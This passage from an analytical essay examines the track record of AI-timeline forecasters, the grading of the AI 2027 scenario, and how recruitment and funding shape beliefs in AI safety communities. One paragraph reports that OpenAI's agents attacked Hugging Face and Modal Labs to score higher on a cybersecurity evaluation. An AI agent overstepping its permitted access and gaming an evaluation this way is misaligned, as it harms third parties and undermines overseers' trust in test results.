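People who build the tests and run unreleased models through them ought to know more than play-money traders, so their success supports the idea that some community members have better evidence. But this was a dozen people forecasting one question, and others in the same circle were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, forecast in mid-January 2026 that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Another group, using data up to April 2026, predicted that by 2028 models would manage seven-minute tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's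 newest model can probably already manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way.

### Marking AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares dated predictions from the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. It calculates how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario and finds that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

Some of the scenario's predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, rather than by June as predicted. The score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that one company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now think the lead among the top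 American companies was two months at most.

The overall figure depends on the authors' choices. Seven of their 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power, so they averaged within categories before averaging across them. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with one path from their model, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the team explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up, not because the speed-up had grown so slowly.

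In August 2026 the team scored the scenario again, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), at 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from this change rather than from faster progress. They also recorded clear misses for mid-2026. China had not merged its AI companies' efforts as the scenario described, and security at the American laboratories was worse than it described.

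At 65% of the scenario's pace, its main event would still come fairly soon. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

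In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in about eight years, and the median superforecaster in about thirteen. It took three, so progress was nearly three times as fast as the experts expected and more than four times as fast as the superforecasters expected. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting progress about one and a half times as fast as it has been. The comparison favors *AI 2027* because it was written three years later, after GPT-4, and has been checked against less than a year of events. Still, the best-known document from the communities was closer to what happened than the tournament forecasts were.

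The team marked its own scenario and chose what to count, though it published its method and spreadsheet so that others could check the marks. Kokotajlo was also more confident because extrapolating from coding speed-ups, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. He supplied the guesses for all three methods himself. He did so before calculating the results, but the team acknowledges in a footnote that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted its existing views. His figure for how fast coding speed-ups grow also partly defers to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Because all three methods rely on Kokotajlo's judgement, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

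Lifland's more cautious judgement held up better than the group's model. When *AI 2027* appeared, the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he said 2030 to allow for what it might have missed. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate, even though the group shortened its timelines slightly in that month's update.

### A date that moved away

In the spring of 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was about May 2030, some five years away. By late July 2026, it was October 2032, more than six years away. This shift is a change of opinion and doesn't show whether the earlier forecast was wrong.

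Sceptics can fairly say that a community member who deferred to Metaculus in early 2025 adopted a shorter timeline than its forecasters later gave. But general AI has not arrived, so it is too early to judge either forecast. The Metaculus median has moved back and forth between about 2030 and 2034 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and much of that movement may be noise. The members of LEAP raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 over roughly the same months.

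### Why nobody can mark a risk estimate

All of these checks concern what AI can do and how widely people use it, so they can't establish whether a P(doom) of 25% is better than one of 0.1%. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to compare the estimates, and if it doesn't, the result fits both. Suppose one person spreads a 25% risk evenly over the years to 2100 and another does the same with 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.04. If the first person expects all the danger to come after AI surpasses people, years without a catastrophe before then are not evidence against their estimate.

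Forecasts about safety are also hard to grade. *AI 2027* describes a company that tells the government its model is "aligned". A commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can check such a statement until something goes badly wrong, and wrote that "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement" until researchers can measure alignment as they measure coding skill.

Some questions in the 2025 survey were closer to risk, such as whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% to a rise from low to medium for cyberattacks, 65% to the same rise for AI acting autonomously, and 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The forecasters, most of whom feared a disaster, thus underestimated the danger rating for weapons, but they overestimated about threefold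 how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. The ratings describe what a model could help someone do, and the damage also depends on many other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes newer questions about smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime, which may have answers within a few years.

The tournament allows a direct test of whether a good record on timelines should make someone's risk estimate more credible, because its organisers could compare each person's accuracy with their risk estimates. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of every long-range risk it checked, so neither the more worried nor the less worried participants can claim to be better forecasters. There were only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, so each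 person's score is a noisy measure of how well they understand AI. The comparison could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

Learning to trust a forecaster's dates for powerful AI justifies only a limited change in someone's estimate of AI risk. She might double the chance she gives to powerful AI arriving by 2040, which would also double her estimate of the risk by that year. She needn't change her view of how dangerous powerful AI would be, although she may reasonably listen more carefully to what the forecaster says about it.

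### Which forecasts people remember

The record of short-timeline forecasters also looks better than it is because people remember the ones who did well. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a description of the next five years in AI. Astral Codex Ten later introduced him with "He got it all right," which Scott Alexander took back in the next line. Export controls on chips and AI victories at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came.

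Others made bolder predictions that their admirers rarely mention. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered a six-figure bet that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None of these predictions came true, though Musk's is hard to judge. Yudkowsky's bold forecasts from around 2000 also failed.

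A few forecasters would have impressive records by chance alone. If 200 bloggers each make ten yes-or-no predictions, each with an even chance of being right, about two bloggers will get at least nine right, and readers will share those two lists. Sceptics benefit from the same kind of selection, since someone who doubted AI in 2025 can quote Musk and leave out the Olympiad medal.

A better test is to choose the forecasters before scoring their predictions. Kokotajlo was already famous when he entered the 2025 survey, where he came 41st out of 413. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. All three did well above average, and each one's worst mistake was predicting faster progress than occurred. The list names only staff who agreed to appear, so it may leave out colleagues who did badly.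 Lifland, who decided how to score the answers, kept his own rank off it.

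## Hiring, funding and dissent inside the communities

Forecast records show who was accurate, but not how so many people who expect both short AI timelines and high AI risk came to work in the same few places. Some researchers have studied how these communities attract and train people.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines four activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves priority) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They open with an imagined computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology. She joins a campus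 group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass people) and finds the forums. She ends up building language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reading safety papers from the same forums.

Ahmed and colleagues describe channels through which beliefs could spread, but they didn't measure anyone's beliefs. They also chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth. Medicine and economics also have career advisers, prizes and funders with favourite topics, so showing that AI safety is unusual would require a comparison. The imagined student might have been worried about AI before she joined the group, or the group might have made her worried.

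### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety researchers are from researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and linked authors who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled which authors were labelled safety or ethics.

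Some of this separation comes from how authors were labeled. Roytburg and Miller counted safety and ethics keywords in each author's papers, and a "pure" safety author is one whose papers contain only safety keywords. Anyone who has written with such an author has at least one safety paper, so they can't be a pure ethics author. Direct links between the two pure groups were therefore impossible, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for that. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration would appear in any network with a few prolific authors.

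In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to judge how far 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4% of them as disengaged. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side. Specialists in most subjects ignore neighbouring fields, though, and the study has no comparison figure for another pair of fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists.

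The field has also grown too fast for its authors to be one group of friends. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which is mainly about how little safety research deals with racial harm, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,300. More than half of the safety papers from those six years appeared in 2025. Silva's definition of safety research covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which a researcher can do without any view on extinction.

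Short timelines may also cause separation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who expect AGI within a couple of years don't want to wait months for a conference, so they publish on LessWrong instead. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. One reason he heard was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Hiring can also favor existing contacts. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer it was much easier to hire someone he already knew.

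### Recruitment without persuasion

The main funder of recruitment is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya, who works on its capacity-building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team tries to bring more talented people into AI safety. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. It funds MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, as well as 80,000 Hours, introductory courses, workshops and university groups.

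These programmes could fill a field with people who hold both beliefs without changing anyone's mind. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but a century away has more urgent problems to work on, and someone who thinks it is close and harmless can join a start-up. Suppose that, of 100,000 students, 20% expect powerful AI soon and 20% think it dangerous, and that the two beliefs are unrelated. Of those with both beliefs, 20% apply to a safety programme, compared with 2% of those with only one and 1% of those with neither. The selectors don't ask about beliefs, but they favour motivated applicants, so they accept 40%, 20% and 10% of applicants from the three groups. Five years later, 75%, 50% and 25% of those accepted are still in the field.

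| Stage | Soon and dangerous | Soon only | Dangerous only | Neither | Share with both beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 4,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 4% |
| Apply | 800 | 320 | 320 | 640 | 38% |
| Get in | 320 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63% |
| Still there after five years | 240 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 75% |

In the table's invented figures, three-quarters of the remaining members hold both beliefs, compared with one student in 25. The two beliefs were unrelated among the students, but among these members they have a correlation of 0.22, about as strong as the link among the leaders at the 2026 summit. The correlation appears because people who hold both beliefs are much more likely to apply than people who hold only one. If either belief were enough to bring people in, the correlation among members would be negative.

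Selectors now have more applicants to choose from. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that the program's admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's.

Some people who disagree also leave. One long-standing effective altruist who strongly disagrees with predictions of near-term AGI wrote that the topic's takeover of the movement had left them "disappointed, disturbed, and alienated". They no longer wanted to discuss such things in the community they had enjoyed until about 2018, and they pointed out that 80,000 Hours had turned almost entirely to AGI. Their departure raised the share of members with short timelines, even though their own views had not changed.

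Funding works in a similar way, since a researcher who concludes that AI is harmless undermines the case for their own safety grant. But one safety funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work that could embarrass it. It is the primary funder of Transformer, which published the criticism of insularity, and under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it paid for the 2023 debate between worried and sceptical forecasters.

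### Beliefs that changed after joining

Asya's team has surveyed people in the field, or likely to enter it, about what shaped their careers. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents listed a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their four main influences. Respondents mentioned university groups most often (82 times), followed by 80,000 Hours (66). They mentioned Yudkowsky's writing 37 times.

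The survey shows that contact with the community changes what people do, but it doesn't show that contact changes what they believe. A university group may only have introduced an already worried student to an employer. The team was also evaluating its own grants, and it didn't survey students who attended the same groups but went into finance.

The career stories that Asya collected describe how some people came to their beliefs about AI. Max decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for the process to go well, before he knew that anyone was working on it. So the community recruited him without needing to persuade him. Adam had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but hadn't expected to live to see it. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, made most of his close friends there, and became convinced that the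 problem was urgent as language models improved. Ryan, who now helps lead MATS, read LessWrong at school but didn't expect AGI soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. Aric left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was a big deal.

Adam and Ryan changed their timelines after they had met the ideas about risk. Adam got new friends and new evidence in the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects. These people are not typical, since Asya chose them for doing what she considers high-impact work and asked them what had influenced them. Someone who arrived with fixed opinions and kept them would have had less to tell her. Also, a language model wrote the summaries.

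Some organisers suspect that newcomers change their beliefs too easily. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, describes people who are confused by the arguments but leave believing the conclusions. Their agreement adds no evidence for those conclusions. The post also discusses the opposite view, that people may do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters.

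### Inside the frontier laboratories

Recruitment should affect AI companies differently from safety charities. The charities mostly attract people who are worried about AI, while the companies can attract anyone who thinks powerful AI is coming, whether they are excited or afraid. Recruitment alone would therefore give the companies staff who agree on timelines but disagree on risk. Public statements are consistent with this, though no representative survey has tested it.

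On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an unusual joint open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

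The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% could sign this as insurance, while one who puts it at 60% could refuse because it was too weak. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also fits a wide range of views. OpenAI expects that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, but it gives no date or probability.

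The 1,324 signatures are not all independent judgements, because people who signed later could see who had already signed, including, in some cases, their own chief executive. Once an employer has endorsed a letter, signing it carries little risk. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI has become respectable inside these companies, but much weaker evidence of how worried each signer is. It also doesn't show why other employees didn't sign, since they may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it.

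Executives with similar timelines draw different conclusions from them. Sam Altman, a leading proponent of faster AI development, said after the attack that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. He called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also has a short timeline, dismisses talk of doom.

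Executives' beliefs are hard to infer from their actions. Each laboratory might prefer that they all slow down, but any laboratory that slows alone loses ground to the rest. A chief executive who is terrified of AI and one who is relaxed about it could therefore both keep building while calling for joint restraint.

The worried executives also don't all fear the same thing. Earlier that summer, Anthropic did not sign a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that Amodei instead emphasised the danger of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, and of criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. These fears don't depend on AI pursuing its own goals. Free models also compete with Anthropic's products, so the company has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason not to support them.

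### Sales talk or inside knowledge

Saying that powerful AI is near helps companies raise money and hire people who want to take part. Warning about its risks can also be good for business. Transformer describes company leaders who say that their models could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people to build them. A company could therefore gain from expressing both beliefs.

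Inside the companies, however, staff seem to find it easier to publish good news. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, commercial pressure should make a laboratory's published work lean towards short timelines and manageable risks. This pressure does not explain why some employees give alarming estimates of extinction risk, which are probably sincere but not necessarily accurate.

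The rival explanation is that staff know more. They can use a model for months before the public sees it, and METR's employees, who also test unreleased models, forecast the growth of time horizons better than play-money traders did. But people should learn more about timelines than about risk from early access, so it would lead them to agree on timelines and disagree on risk, as recruitment and commercial interest would.

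Comparisons within a company could help to separate the three explanations. Transformer reports that early access varies, and that some laboratory employees say they have little more than academics do. If employees without early access had timelines as short as those with it, inside knowledge could not be the main reason for short timelines, unless colleagues with access had told them what they had seen. Former staff would also be informative, since they no longer have an employer to please. Kokotajlo still expects powerful AI soon, but he left OpenAI because he was worried, so his example is weak evidence about colleagues who weren't.

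### Disagreement among members

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes interviews with 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to set aside other people's opinions and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like existing language models, perhaps with some additions, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The remaining interviewees either didn't discuss these questions or gave no clear answer.

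Some people doubted that language models would be enough. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, said developers would eventually run out of training data and might then need a system that learns more efficiently. Daniel Filan recalled that people had once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the exciting breakthrough. He suspected people were making the same mistake with language models. When the interviewer asked about the community's mistakes, insularity and a lack of independent thought were among the most common answers.

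Everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI could be an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI, where the most pessimistic researchers work, was available. The range of opinion among people who have studied the subject is probably wider at both ends than in the sample.

Others have published attacks on the case for high risk. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the forecaster Matthew Barnett and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company with a commercial reason to think AI is safe, complain that their critics have no standard argument or single text for them to answer (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They also think the prediction of doom can't be tested. An EA Forum user who liked the essay reposted it there, and a commenter replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who would accept only empirical evidence.

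Some members have also lengthened their timelines or lowered their risk estimates. Kokotajlo moved his median date later while his team was writing *AI 2027*, and three worried forecasters lowered their risk estimates in the 2023 debate. The political response to AI had reassured those three, but it did not affect the argument about misaligned AI, so they could raise their estimates again if regulation failed. By the autumn of 2026, members were telling journalists that they had moved toward shorter timelines or higher risk estimates.

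How members treat dissent seems to depend on its form. LessWrong users welcomed titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model. On the EA Forum, a broader complaint that short timelines rest on stories, improvised models and misused benchmarks got at least one reply from a reader who was downvoting it as unhelpful. Two academics who criticised the methods of existential-risk research wrote that they had faced an "unbelievably high" burden of proof compared with papers closer to the orthodox view. People whose papers are criticised often feel this way, and titotal's post may have been better than the others. But a critic who checks a model's code spends weeks on it and accepts the forecasters' way of arguing, which many sceptics reject altogether. If those sceptics get a colder reception and leave, later surveys of members will show more agreement than the members' arguments produced.
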